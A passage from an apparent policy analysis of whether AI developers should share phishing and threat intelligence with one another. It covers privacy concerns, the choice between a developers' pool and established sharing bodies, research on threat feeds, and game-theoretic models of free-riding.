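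Members could also publish what they had shared after, say, 30 days. Proofpoint published SweetSpecter's indicators quickly, so a short delay is at least possible. By then, an account of the workshop trick would help outsiders more than the domains would. Members would have to leave out the details that had exposed the attack.

None of this answers Gomez's main complaint, which was about rules. But that complaint gives no reason to withhold a phishing domain from a competitor, and one of his own premises supports sharing it. He writes that cyber offence is getting cheaper "faster than defenses are getting better". If he is right, Cohere would be safer if it joined a channel for sharing warnings.

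### Users' data

Privacy groups began objecting to threat sharing long before AI developers began doing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, attacked one round of proposals in *Dangerously Vague Cybersecurity Legislation Threatens Civil Liberties*. According to Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026), early bills met public distrust of government surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Opinion shifted after a huge breach in 2015 at the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act that year. The Act protects companies from liability when they share threat information under its terms.

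Critics say this protection is too generous. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: CISA 2015 Safe Harbor at Risk as September 2025 Deadline Nears*, they object that companies are protected even if they share excessive or inaccurate information, and that the duty to make "reasonable efforts" to remove personal details is vague and weakly enforced. Civil-liberties groups also worry that agencies will use indicators for purposes other than security, as Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it’s too late* notes. Not every privacy group wants the Act to end. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology was cautious when Congress began to consider renewing it. Friedman (2025), in *Privacy advocate raises concerns over revisiting CISA 2015 for potential changes*, quotes him asking what any amendment would mean for personally identifiable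 information and "what steps should be taken to safeguard that".

Supporters reply that the sender must remove the personal data before sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* lists this among the Act's requirements, and Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, adds that organisations must guard against unauthorised disclosure of what they receive.

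How well this reply works depends on the source of the data. It works well for the Heron email, because Priya's employer can delete her name, her address and the title of her talk, and nearly all the remaining indicators (a domain, a server address, a subject line) belong to the attacker. The sender's address needs more care, because it might belong to an innocent person whose mailbox the attacker took over. If the attacker used a real person's name, as TA419 did with Lynne Parker's, removing the name would make the warning useless, though Parker would presumably want people to be warned.

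Data from developers' own services is much more sensitive. When OpenAI investigates an attacker who uses ChatGPT, the evidence is a customer's conversations, payment details and login records. Suppose a developer mistakenly closes the account of the teacher who asked for sample phishing emails for a class. If it then shares her email address with five other developers as an indicator, she could lose access to all their models in one afternoon, and no company would have to tell her why. Removing the personal data doesn't solve this, because the recipients want to match the account identity.

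Developers could reduce the harm by sharing only the pattern of requests, or by treating another company's report as a reason to investigate an account but never as sufficient reason to close it. They could also offer a shared appeals process. Warnings about phishing emails sent to staff need none of these safeguards, so the privacy objection is a reason to keep account data separate from those warnings but little reason to withhold them.

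### The case for established bodies and government

The remaining view accepts that sharing is useful and objects to the guest list:

1. Attackers who are interested in AI developers also target the people around them. TA419 wrote to think tanks, universities and law firms, and the Mixpanel attacker stole OpenAI customers' details from a supplier.
2. AI is one tool among many. In IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the information technology industry's sharing centre points out that nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing or for customised malware, and that a centre should look at all the threats its members face.
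3. Trusted channels already exist. The IT-ISAC says that nothing prevents the government from using them to share what it knows today. Meserole, too, told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than "standing up new institutions from scratch".
4. Developers need help that only governments can give. Gekker and colleagues write that developers face threats from states "that exceed what any single company can address alone", and they want governments to share classified intelligence with them.
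5. Developers should therefore send their warnings through bodies that reach all the likely targets.

The evidence for the opening premise is stronger than any evidence for a pool limited to developers. A channel between developers would not have reached any of TA419's known targets. They would have needed someone who could pass a warning about the flattering invitations to a think tank.

Established bodies might not have reached those experts either, because they mostly serve particular industries and an analyst at a small think tank may belong to none of them. Alex Engler, whom the false Parker approached, found out about the deception by asking others in his field, and a sector body would find it hard to be quicker.

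The IT-ISAC was also addressing a slightly different question, which was whether the US government should create a new centre for AI security threats, as it had proposed in July 2025. The IT-ISAC argued against the proposal. Its point about tools concerns attackers who use AI against everyone, and it doesn't say who should warn AI developers about attacks on their weights. *AI Integrity* also criticises the proposal, but because the planned centre would serve industries that use AI and omit the companies that build it. It calls instead for a centre that includes developers, data-centre operators and national security agencies.

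All these organisations have their own interests to protect. An established sharing centre has reason to resist a new one that would compete for members and government attention. When Meserole asks policymakers to strengthen existing channels, he includes the Forum's own agreement, so he can want something different from the IT-ISAC even when their wording is almost the same.

Supporters of a developers' pool have two good replies. The first is that a larger audience makes senders more careful. Priya's employer might describe an attempt to steal its model weights to five security teams it knows, but would probably say less to several hundred companies. The second is that government involvement can also make senders more careful. The Frontier Model Forum writes that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will expose them to regulators, competitors or lawsuits, and Meserole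 wants agencies to clarify when the public could obtain information that a company gave them in confidence.

The other reply is that a body covering a whole industry will send an AI developer many warnings that have nothing to do with it. The Forum warns that a body with an open-ended mandate can overwhelm its members with information that arrives "without context, prioritization, or clear relevance". This is still a problem, but a smaller one than it used to be, since a model can now sort incoming warnings, much as OpenAI's models already sort its security alerts.

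People who distrust a developers' pool also disagree about government channels. Gomez wants a larger role for government because he distrusts the leading companies. The privacy groups based much of their case on what government agencies might do with the data. A public body might satisfy Gomez but alarm the privacy groups, unless it accepted only indicators that contained no personal information.

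A developer can use more than one channel. It could give a few other developers the full story of the Heron email and send a sector body only the domain and a sentence about the workshop trick. OpenAI seems to want something like this. Its April 2026 plan calls for stronger cooperation across AI labs and for connecting with the intelligence-sharing channels that government already uses, according to Help Net Security. Nextgov reports that Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said this year that his office was also working on ways to share information quickly "in both directions".

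### Four questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a warning from one developer stops an attack on another that would otherwise have succeeded. Brockman and the Forum assume that it often does. If it rarely does, because attackers change their domains or never write to a second developer, the benefit may not justify even a small risk of collusion or of exposing users' data.

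The case for a pool also depends on companies that compete for the same customers sending each other warnings that are prompt and detailed enough to use. They might instead wait for the others to do the work, or send only information they lose nothing by sharing.

The law limits how far developers can pool their defences. Amodei thinks that cooperation on safety may need an exemption from antitrust law, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that it does not, according to Infocom. They disagreed about cooperation to slow development, and sharing phishing indicators may not raise the same antitrust problem. Privacy critics want stricter rules on personal data than those in the 2015 Act.

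The developers could run the channel through their own forum, or leave it to an established sharing centre or a public agency. Whoever runs it will decide which companies may join, what they must remove before sending a warning, and whether anyone outside learns how well the channel worked.

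## Whether shared threat intelligence stops attacks

A warning from Priya's company about the Heron email will stop an attack on a rival only if the attacker reuses something, such as the domain, the malware or the workshop trick. Priya's company must first notice the attempt, which is harder the more convincing the email is. The warning must then arrive before the attacker writes to the rival, and the rival's security team must be able to act on it, for example by blocking the domain or alerting everyone who is about to give a talk.

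A warning stops an attack only if reuse, detection, timely arrival and effective action all happen. If each has a 70% chance, given that the earlier steps went well, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

### Five developers in eight days

In a hypothetical example, an attacker emails five AI developers, one developer on each of days 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the first developer detects the attack on day 1. If that developer shares the phishing domain at once and the others start blocking it on day 2, they stop all four later attempts. If lawyers take several days to review the warning and the others start blocking the domain on day 7, they stop only the attempt on day 8.

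This assumes that the attacker uses the same domain throughout. If only a quarter of the later attempts reuse it, fast sharing stops an average of one attempt instead of four, and slow sharing stops an average of 0.25. The risk that fast sharing stops nothing depends on how the attacker reuses the domain. If each attempt independently has a 25% chance of reusing it, the risk is 32%. If there is a 25% chance that the attacker uses the same domain for every target, and otherwise they change it every time, the risk is 75%.

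An attacker who wrote to all five developers on day 0 would leave no time to prevent the attack. On day 1, the others could still search their mail logs for the domain, find anyone who had clicked, and end the stolen sessions.

A warning prevents a break-in only if it stops an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. If each developer's own filters and passkeys would have defeated nine in ten attempts anyway, a warning that stops four attempts prevents 0.4 break-ins on average, and a warning that stops one prevents 0.1. Sharing therefore helps most against attacks that those defences tend to miss.

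The calculation is different for tradecraft, because attackers reuse a trick more often than a domain, but recipients take longer to act on it and recognise it less reliably. Suppose that three-quarters of the later attempts use the workshop trick, that the other developers need until day 4 to write a detection rule and brief their staff, and that these measures catch half of the attempts that use the trick. Of the three attempts on days 4, 6 and 8, they would stop an average of 3 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 1.1.

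| What the first developer shares | When the others can act | Later attempts they stop, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Domain, always reused | Day 2 | 4 |
| Domain, always reused | Day 7 | 1 |
| Domain, reused a quarter of the time | Day 2 | 1 |
| Domain, reused a quarter of the time | Day 7 | 0.25 |
| Workshop trick | Day 4 | About 1.1 |
| Domain (reused a quarter of the time) and workshop trick | Days 2 and 4 | About 1.8, if the two kinds of reuse are independent |

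In this campaign, knowing the attacker's trick is hardly more useful than a fast warning about the domain. But if the attacker returns a month later with new domains and the same habits, blocking the old domain stops none of the five attempts, while the rule and the briefing are already in place and stop about 1.9 of them.

### What threat feeds contain and what they miss

Most research on threat sharing concerns feeds, regularly updated lists of indicators that a company can subscribe to. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) collected 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. They sorted the addresses by six kinds of threat, such as spam, scanning (probing machines for weaknesses) and servers that control malware, and compared the feeds within each kind.

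Most indicators appeared in only one feed. This was true of 73% of scanning addresses, 88% of addresses that tried to guess passwords by brute force, and more than 97% of indicators for the other kinds of threat. The researchers found much the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on data from 2016.

Li and colleagues checked how many scanners the feeds missed by comparing them with an independent record from a network telescope, a large block of mostly unused internet addresses where almost any visitor is suspicious. The telescope covered more than 16 million addresses and recorded about 20.7 million scanners in three months. All the scanning feeds together contained 1.7% of them. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds contained only about 10%.

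Spear-phishers choose their targets, whereas scanning is indiscriminate, so they are more like the attackers studied in *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020). One of the researchers was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading commercial threat intelligence vendors. High-end subscriptions of this kind cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The researchers compared what each vendor had published from 2013 to 2018 about 22 threat actors that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for an actor appeared in both vendors' data, depending on the type of indicator. The highest overlap was 21%, for one actor's IP addresses.

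The researchers assumed that an indicator stays valid for 360 days, which if anything raises the overlap. But they had to use a public list to match the vendors' different names for the same groups. If the list is wrong about some groups, the comparison will show little overlap for them even if both vendors tracked them perfectly.

### Two explanations for low overlap

Low overlap may mean that each company sees a different part of the attackers' activity, in which case pooling gives everybody much more. It may also mean that every company misses nearly all of the activity, in which case even the pool has large gaps. Both can be true at once. Suppose two developers each record 100 phishing domains belonging to one group, and four domains are on both lists. If the lists are independent random samples, the second developer found 4% of the first developer's domains, so it probably found about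 4% of all the group's domains, which puts the total at about 2,500. Pooling nearly doubles each list, to 196 domains, but leaves about 92% of the total undiscovered. (Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.)

The estimate fails if the attackers prepare separate domains for each target. The two lists will then have nothing in common, even if each developer has found every domain used against it, and swapping them will protect neither developer. Li and colleagues studied a set of file hashes that may be an example. It came from a contributor to Facebook's threat-sharing platform and held more than 944,000 hashes, over 99.99% of which appeared in no other feed. The researchers checked a sample on VirusTotal, a service that scans files and links with dozens of security scanners. VirusTotal had the files for about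 half of the sample, but no scanner had flagged them. The researchers thought the contributor might be tracking threats aimed specifically at Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions.

Two more measurements would help tell these explanations apart. An independent record like the telescope's shows how much the whole pool misses. Measuring what pooling adds requires taking the indicators one company held on a certain date and searching another company's later logs for them. If the indicators turn up in attacks the second company didn't notice, a warning would have helped.

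The telescope shows that the pool misses nearly all scanning, but there is some evidence that pooling adds a lot to phishing detection. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which companies paid to find phishing sites missed a large share of those aimed at their own clients, although competitors had already found them. This may not apply to the Heron case, because those companies looked for fake websites on behalf of many clients, while the Heron attacker needs only one page for one engineer.

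### How fast warnings spread

When an indicator appeared in both commercial vendors' data, the second vendor published it more than a month after the first on average. This average is rough because it is based on only 16 cases in one direction and 28 in the other. The vendors apparently made no successful use of each other's data, so the delay measures how long the second vendor took to find the indicator itself. That makes the delay an argument for sharing. If the first vendor had told the second, the second vendor's customers might have had the indicator a month earlier, though the attackers might already have stopped using it.

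Public sharing can be faster. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers about six million records from ten public sources, dating from October 2014 to April 2023, all in STIX, the usual machine-readable format for threat intelligence. About 72% of the web addresses appeared in these sources on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal, but malware signatures came much more slowly. In the slides for their talk, Jin and colleagues also report weak statistical evidence that shared records followed news reports of security incidents by 2 to 12 days. In the five-developer example, a 12-day delay would be too long to help anyone.

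Warnings also tend to be scarcest when attacks begin. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) tracked the indicators for six software vulnerabilities from the day each vulnerability became public. In several cases, publication began slowly, rose sharply and then tailed off, like infections in an epidemic, so most indicators came too late to help the earliest victims.

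*Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, February 2026) reports the most direct measurement of sharing. The researchers wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and submitted them to 30 security vendors. Each time someone ran one, it contacted a web address unique to that run and sent a code for the machine it was running on. It also left behind a modified copy of itself containing the history of earlier runs. The researchers could therefore follow a program, or just its web address, from one company to the next.

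Two-thirds of the vendors analysed the programs, and the first analysis almost always came within half an hour. Only 17% of the vendors shared their findings. Sharing often took hours or days, and these delays meant that it took up to 20% longer for someone to block or suspend an address. But once the information circulated, it almost always led somebody to act against the supposed threat.

The experiment shows that information given to one company can lead another to block an attack it has never seen. Most vendors could extract the information within minutes, so the weak point was their willingness to share it. However, the programs imitated ordinary malware, and the researchers submitted them directly to the vendors, whereas somebody has to suspect a tailored email before it can be reported.

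### False alarms and unusable warnings

A security team can receive too many warnings. Jin and colleagues counted an average of 2,063 unique records a day from public sources. If a developer loaded them all into its systems and 1% matched harmless traffic, it would get about 20 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, these would take ten hours to check. An analyst who has already dismissed 15 alarms that day may also dismiss a real attack.

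False alarms can cause problems if a company blocks addresses automatically. Li and colleagues studied 47 address feeds and found that 21 contained addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and the file-sharing service Dropbox. An AI developer that blocked GitHub because of a shared indicator would probably disrupt its engineers' work within minutes.

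Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals for their 2020 study of commercial vendors. One manager described phoning customers at two in the morning about critical alerts that turned out to be false, and said this happened "very often". Customers generally valued small, carefully selected feeds because these saved their analysts' time, and worried much less about what the feeds left out. In a 2019 survey reported by TechTarget, 85% of companies considered threat intelligence important but only 41% used it effectively to reduce risk. The survey is old, but it suggests that analysts are short of time, which matches what the interviewees said.

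Many shared records are also hard to use. Only 0.09% of the indicators in one version of the STIX format came with a rule for detecting the attack. In the newer version, 98% described the attackers' methods only in prose, which software of the time could not easily turn into a rule. Current language models can do much of that work, so this obstacle is probably smaller now. But *DisCTI* (2026) still describes the analysis needed to send each warning to the right people as manual and expensive.

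### A pool of 4,000 volunteers

In March 2020, a security specialist started the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, the largest volunteer experiment in sharing threat intelligence that researchers have followed closely. More than 4,000 people and organisations joined to exchange indicators of pandemic-related attacks, and the coalition published a free blocklist. Its founders hoped that members would set aside their usual competition during the emergency. Bouwman and colleagues joined openly as researchers and described the result in *Helping hands*.

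The coalition's group for submitting indicators admitted 738 users, but only 47 submitted any, and ten of those 47 made 90% of the contributions. Most of the blocklist came from commercial security firms.

The coalition avoided false alarms by checking each submitted domain on VirusTotal. It added a domain to the blocklist if at least ten scanners had already flagged it as malicious, and dropped it if fewer than four had. Volunteers were supposed to review the rest by hand but probably couldn't keep up. Only about 5% of the domains that users submitted through the group reached the blocklist. A tool that let all members help with the reviews became available in June, after most of them had stopped taking part.

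This rule worked well against false alarms. The researchers inspected 250 newly listed domains by hand and judged only three to be legitimate, although 71% were already offline and could not be checked. On a competing list of pandemic-related domains, 13% were false alarms, including the domain of a welding supplier in Wuhan. But a domain that ten scanners recognise is already widely known, and the rule would almost certainly have rejected the Heron domain, which the attacker registered to deceive one person. For a targeted attack, an investigation of the email by one trusted security team has to count for more than the number of scanners that recognise it.

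The coalition did help in its own specialty. Somebody had already acted against 58.4% of all the domains on the blocklist before they were listed, but against only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Users could therefore have blocked about three-quarters of the COVID-19 domains before anybody else intervened. The researchers treat this as evidence that the community added something. A pool of AI developers might also be most useful for threats that general security firms don't look for. However, the pandemic-related domains were a small part of the blocklist, and the study doesn't count the attacks that users avoided.

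### Did a warning ever save anyone?

The outside tip about SweetSpecter helped OpenAI's investigation but, by the company's own account, did not stop the emails. OpenAI still presents the case as an example of why sharing matters, and credits industry partners with "a key role in identifying" the failed attempts. The tip's benefit was to the investigation rather than to preventing a break-in.

Convincing evidence that one company's warning protected another would have to include the date of the warning and a later attack that reused something the warning described. It would also have to show that the recipient's other defences would have failed. Neither the SweetSpecter case nor OpenAI's claim to have shared the attackers' tradecraft with other developers meets this test.

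The head of a threat-intelligence team at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that informal warnings from other companies in the sector quite often arrived before those from its paid providers. Paid services can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The oil companies share these warnings even though they compete with each other, as AI developers do. The interviewee gave no example of an attack that such a warning stopped.

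Successful warnings may also leave little evidence. If a developer blocks a domain after a warning and a filter later silently discards an email from it, nobody may connect the two unless the filter records which rule it applied. A company that kept such records would still have to decide whether to publish them.

### How far the results apply to AI developers

None of these studies measured spear-phishing against AI developers or counted break-ins that sharing had prevented. The few leading developers differ from ordinary industry in some ways that make sharing look more promising and in others that make it look less so.

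The main difficulty is that a state-backed attacker with few targets can prepare a new domain for each one. In the example, that would cut domain reuse from a quarter to nearly nothing. The commercial vendors' data on the same 22 actors overlaps little, which could mean that attackers change their infrastructure often, but poor detection by the vendors would explain it equally well.

Attackers can tailor an email to its target and still reuse other parts of the attack. SweetSpecter wrote a new lure for OpenAI's staff but reused known malware and a nearly unchanged shortcut file, and TA419 sent different invitations in the names of the same few people. Developers are therefore more likely to benefit from sharing the shortcut file, the type of invitation or the name of the person being impersonated than from sharing a list of domains. Most of the studies of feeds count addresses, domains and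 file hashes, so they provide little evidence about this kind of sharing and may understate how well it could work.

Detection is also harder to predict. Spear-phishing involves fewer emails than mass phishing, so there are fewer to notice, but AI developers have more skilled staff than most companies. If five developers share warnings and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing a campaign, the chance that at least one notices is 67%. These chances may not be independent, because an email good enough to fool one security team may fool them all.

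A small group has advantages in speed and relevance. Five security teams that know one another can warn everyone with a single message, and each can ask the sender what a detail means. They would probably exchange a few warnings a month, so even if half were irrelevant, checking them would take little work. The coalition's experience suggests a different danger, that one or two members will do nearly all the sharing.

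Sharing adds less where a developer's defences are already strong. A warning about a relayed login page prevents little at a company that requires passkeys everywhere, but it could matter a great deal at a smaller developer that still accepts one-time codes. Warnings also matter for personal accounts, job applicants and suppliers, which a developer's own controls cover poorly.

### Measurements that developers could publish

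A few numbers a year from the members of the Frontier Model Forum would answer much of the question:

- **Reuse:** how many targeted campaigns the members detected, and in how many of them a second member found the same domain, malware or trick in its own records.
- **Speed:** the median time from the first message to its detection, from detection to the warning, and from the warning to action by the recipients.
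- **Prevention:** how many attempts arrived after a warning about them, and how many of those the recipient's other defences would have missed.
- **False alarms:** how many warnings led recipients to investigate or block something harmless.

To measure how many attacks shared indicators prevent, the mail system would have to record whether its ordinary filters would have let a matching email through before it blocks that email. This puts no staff at risk, because the system blocks the email either way. The resulting figure would still overstate the benefit somewhat, since an employee might have ignored the email or a passkey might have stopped the attack.

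Members could measure reuse from old records. They could give a trusted outsider their dated indicators from the past two years, and the outsider could calculate how often one member's indicator later appeared at another and how many days' notice a warning would have given. Private set intersection would let members find matching entries without revealing the rest of their lists to anyone. Comparing tradecraft would take longer, because analysts would have to agree on what counts as the same technique.

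The developers could also test how quickly they act on each other's warnings with a drill modelled on the experiment by Galloway and colleagues. One member would send the others a warning about a harmless domain registered for the drill, and each would record when its systems began to block it. Within a week, the drill would show whether members take hours or days to block a domain after a warning, without revealing anything about a real attack.

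Small numbers would remain a problem. If members shared warnings about 20 campaigns and none later reached a second developer, the true rate of reuse could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. It might take several years of data to tell whether reuse is uncommon or almost absent. A single well-documented case would at least show that sharing can work between AI developers, if the warning stopped an email that the recipient's own filters would have delivered.

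## Whether competing firms have reason to share

Even if warnings between AI developers stop attacks, each developer does best by receiving the others' warnings and sending none, which economists call free-riding. A company that describes an attack to its rivals uses its analysts' time, admits that it was targeted and may reveal how it detected the attack, while most of the protection goes to the rivals.

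### One exchange between two developers

Suppose Priya's company and a rival have each investigated a phishing campaign that the other has not noticed. Sending a warning lowers the sender's payoff by 1, through staff time, embarrassment and exposure, and raises the recipient's by 3. Each cell below lists the payoff to Priya's company first.

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Priya's company shares** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
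| **Priya's company withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the rival shares, Priya's company gets 3 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If the rival withholds, Priya's company gets 0 by withholding and −1 by sharing. Withholding is better by 1 either way, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore withhold and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

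A firm still has a reason to withhold its warning in a larger group. If each of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum sends one warning to the other five, each gets 5 × 3 − 1 = 14, but a member that sends none while the rest share gets 5 × 3 = 15.

### Repeated exchanges

Attackers come back, so a developer can decide whether to warn its rival based on whether the rival shared last time. Suppose both companies share until one of them withholds, after which both stop permanently. Let d be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Impatience lowers d, and so does any chance that there will be no next round.

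A company that keeps sharing gets 2 + 2d + 2d² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − d). A company that withholds gets 3 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if 2/(1 − d) ≥ 3. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 2 ≥ 3 − 3d, so d must be at least 1/3.

Companies that exchange warnings every month can easily meet this condition, because the arrangement fails only if one of them values next month less than a third as much as this month. Even a developer that expects the next two years to decide the whole market would normally be patient enough to keep sharing.

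A developer would lose more by sharing some warnings than others. Most warnings would concern failed attempts, but a developer that had lost control of an account might lose 10 by sharing that. At d = 0.8, the future cooperation it would lose by withholding the warning is worth 2 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 8, so it would keep quiet even if its rival were certain to find out. Repeated dealing may therefore produce many warnings about failed attacks but few about successful ones, from which rivals would probably learn more.

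### Withholding that nobody notices

The threat to stop sharing only works if the rival discovers that something was withheld. If Priya's company never mentions the Heron email, the rival can't tell whether the company withheld something or just wasn't attacked that month. It might find out much later, from a security firm's report or a legal filing. Anthropic, for example, told investors that job applicants with false identities had targeted it. A developer that had received no warning about them could ask Anthropic why.

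Let q be the chance that the rival notices withholding in any round. A company that withholds once gets 3 now, and cooperation continues with probability 1 − q. Sharing is at least as good as withholding if 2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d(1 − q) × 2/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/(1 + 2q). If there is also a chance e that mistaken suspicion ends cooperation even though both companies shared, the condition becomes d ≥ 1/(1 + 2q − 3e).

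| Chance that the rival notices withholding | Lowest d at which sharing pays, with no false suspicion | The same, with a 5% chance of false suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.98 | None |

In the last row, a 5% chance of false suspicion makes cooperation break down more often after honest behaviour than after withholding, so no amount of patience makes sharing worthwhile. False suspicion also does damage in the other rows. If the chance is 5% a month, cooperation has a 46% chance of ending within a year even if nobody withholds anything.

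A milder penalty than ending all cooperation would help sustain sharing. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, analyse a repeated version of this game for any number of firms, where monitoring is sometimes wrong. They show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain nearly full disclosure if an independent body publishes ratings of how honestly each firm shares. In their two-firm example, a bad rating for one firm lowers its future payoff and raises the other's. Because the penalties never fall on both firms at once, a mistaken rating does not end cooperation.

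Without a rating body, the result requires at least three firms and a way for them to compare suspicions. A firm's report about the others does not affect its own payoff, so it gains nothing by lying.

AI developers fit part of this model well, since they are few and will face attackers for years. The assumptions about monitoring are less realistic. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that a monitor costs nothing and catches concealment more than half the time. An outsider without access to a developer's incident records would probably miss more than half of the phishing attempts that the developer had not disclosed. The proof requires only that ratings carry some information, but less accurate ratings may require firms to be more patient, and Naghizadeh and Liu do not say how much more.

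### Quotas, audits and personal trust

Rival security companies have tried to solve the problem through a non-profit, the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members must contribute threat intelligence. The idea for the alliance dates from 2014, when companies still guarded such intelligence as a competitive advantage, according to Unit 42's *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which founded the alliance with Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec.

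At first each member had to supply 1,000 new attack samples a day. eWeek's *Cyber-Threat Data Sharing Off to Slow Start Despite U.S. Legislation* describes this as a defence against "leeches", companies that only consume what others share. The alliance later introduced a scoring system, described in Computerworld, that required each member to earn 10,000 points a day. A member earned 5 points for an indicator that the alliance had not seen before and 10 for each piece of context. It could reach the total with 2,000 bare indicators, or with 400 that each came with two pieces of context. In 2018 SiliconANGLE reported that members were sharing more than 65,000 packages of intelligence a day.

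Michael Daniel, the alliance's chief executive, told SC Media that the alliance could expel a freeloader but had never had to. This may mean the rule works, or that the minimum is easy to meet. Many other sharing bodies are more lenient. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, notes that some ISAC members consume more than they contribute and still keep all the benefits.

A daily quota would not suit AI developers, which might detect a handful of targeted campaigns in one month and none in the next. They would have to pad their contributions to meet it. Quotas also don't count some useful information, such as the fact that a company has not seen a particular attack. When the WannaCry malware spread in 2017, security companies assumed that it was arriving by email and that they had missed the messages. The alliance's 14 members at the time compared notes and found that none of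 them had seen such an email, which suggested that the malware was spreading another way. Daniel estimates that comparing notes probably saved 24 to 72 hours.

A small group could instead require each member to sign a monthly statement of how many targeted campaigns it had detected and how many it had shared. A company that withheld the Heron warning would then have to lie in writing, and later evidence might expose the lie. An auditor could also check the statements against the company's incident records. But audits can't reveal attacks the company failed to detect, and a company that must report whatever it finds may search less carefully.

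A neutral operator can reduce the embarrassment of sharing. Under its *Operating Rules*, FS-ISAC, the sharing centre for financial firms, passes on members' information without naming the source. The operator still knows who contributes, so it could enforce a minimum contribution. But anonymity is hard to preserve among six AI developers. If a warning describes an email from a confused ChatGPT user, everyone will guess that the warning came from OpenAI.

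Personal trust may work better than rules for the most sensitive warnings. Neil Jenkins, writing as the alliance's chief analytic officer, calls building trust among members perhaps the most important task. An analyst who knows her counterpart at a rival can ask whether he has seen a certain domain, and he may hesitate to deceive someone whose help he will need later. But the connection may end when either of them changes jobs.

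### Whether sharing makes the recipient spend less

A firm may have reason to withhold a warning even if sending it costs nothing. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. When a firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects its partner.

Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on security without sharing, and sharing gives each firm the benefit of half of what the other spends. Each firm then spends 6.67 and gets another 3.33 worth of protection from its partner, so both are as safe as before at two-thirds of the cost. In more general versions of the model, security can rise or fall. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and its risk of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. Its total expected cost still falls, as it does in every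 version of the model.

These results assume that somebody enforces the sharing. If the firms decide for themselves how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. The more a firm shares, the less its partner spends, and the less the firm gets back.

Phishing warnings probably don't have this effect. A developer would not drop passkeys because a rival had sent it the domain of a fake login page, and a warning about a new trick might lead it to spend more. The model better describes the sharing of finished defences, such as a tested detection rule that saves the recipient from writing its own.

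Gordon and colleagues also consider a scheme that pays each member a fixed sum and charges it for the other's losses. A firm would then save money by preventing a rival's breach. But the operator would have to measure those losses, and two AI developers would struggle to agree on the value of a stolen training method.

For simplicity, the model also assumes that a firm neither gains nor loses when its partner suffers a breach. But a breach at one AI developer could help or hurt its rivals. If customers' chats leaked, some of those customers might move to a rival, whereas a theft of model weights could harm every developer.

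This can change the answer to the original game. Suppose the sender gains a fraction k of the 3 that its warning is worth to the recipient. Sharing then changes the sender's payoff by 3k − 1, so the sender does better by sharing, even in a single round, if k is above one-third. The fraction might be that high for a warning that protects model weights, but it is close to zero for one that protects a payroll file, and negative if the sender would have won the recipient's customers after a breach. Priya's company often can't tell at first what the attacker wanted, so it would have to guess k.

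### Why competition might encourage sharing

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) finds that firms share more when competition between them is stronger. In its model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing may drive away some of a firm's customers if news of its breaches leaks. But it also makes the rival's product more attractive, so the rival can raise its price, and the sharing firm then has less need to cut its own. This benefit is greatest where the products are close substitutes and price competition is strongest. Larger firms also share more in the model, because they recover the cost of security over more sales.

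The conclusion depends on customers rewarding a firm for the security information it receives from rivals. Without that reward, neither firm shares. Free-riding can also return when security costs grow with sales, because shared information then lowers the rival's costs, and the rival may cut its prices.

AI developers sell fairly close substitutes, but the mechanism seems implausible for phishing. Anthropic's customers would not pay more for Claude because OpenAI had sent Anthropic a malicious domain, since they would never hear about it. They can see that a company belongs to a forum or has signed an open letter, but a company can do both without sending any useful warnings. The model therefore better explains why developers would join a sharing arrangement than why they would contribute to it.

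Gal-Or and Ghose also find that both firms share more if one commits first. That supports the idea of a public promise by one large developer to warn the others promptly. But the promise would encourage the others only if they could tell that the developer was keeping it.

### Motives for silence at AI developers

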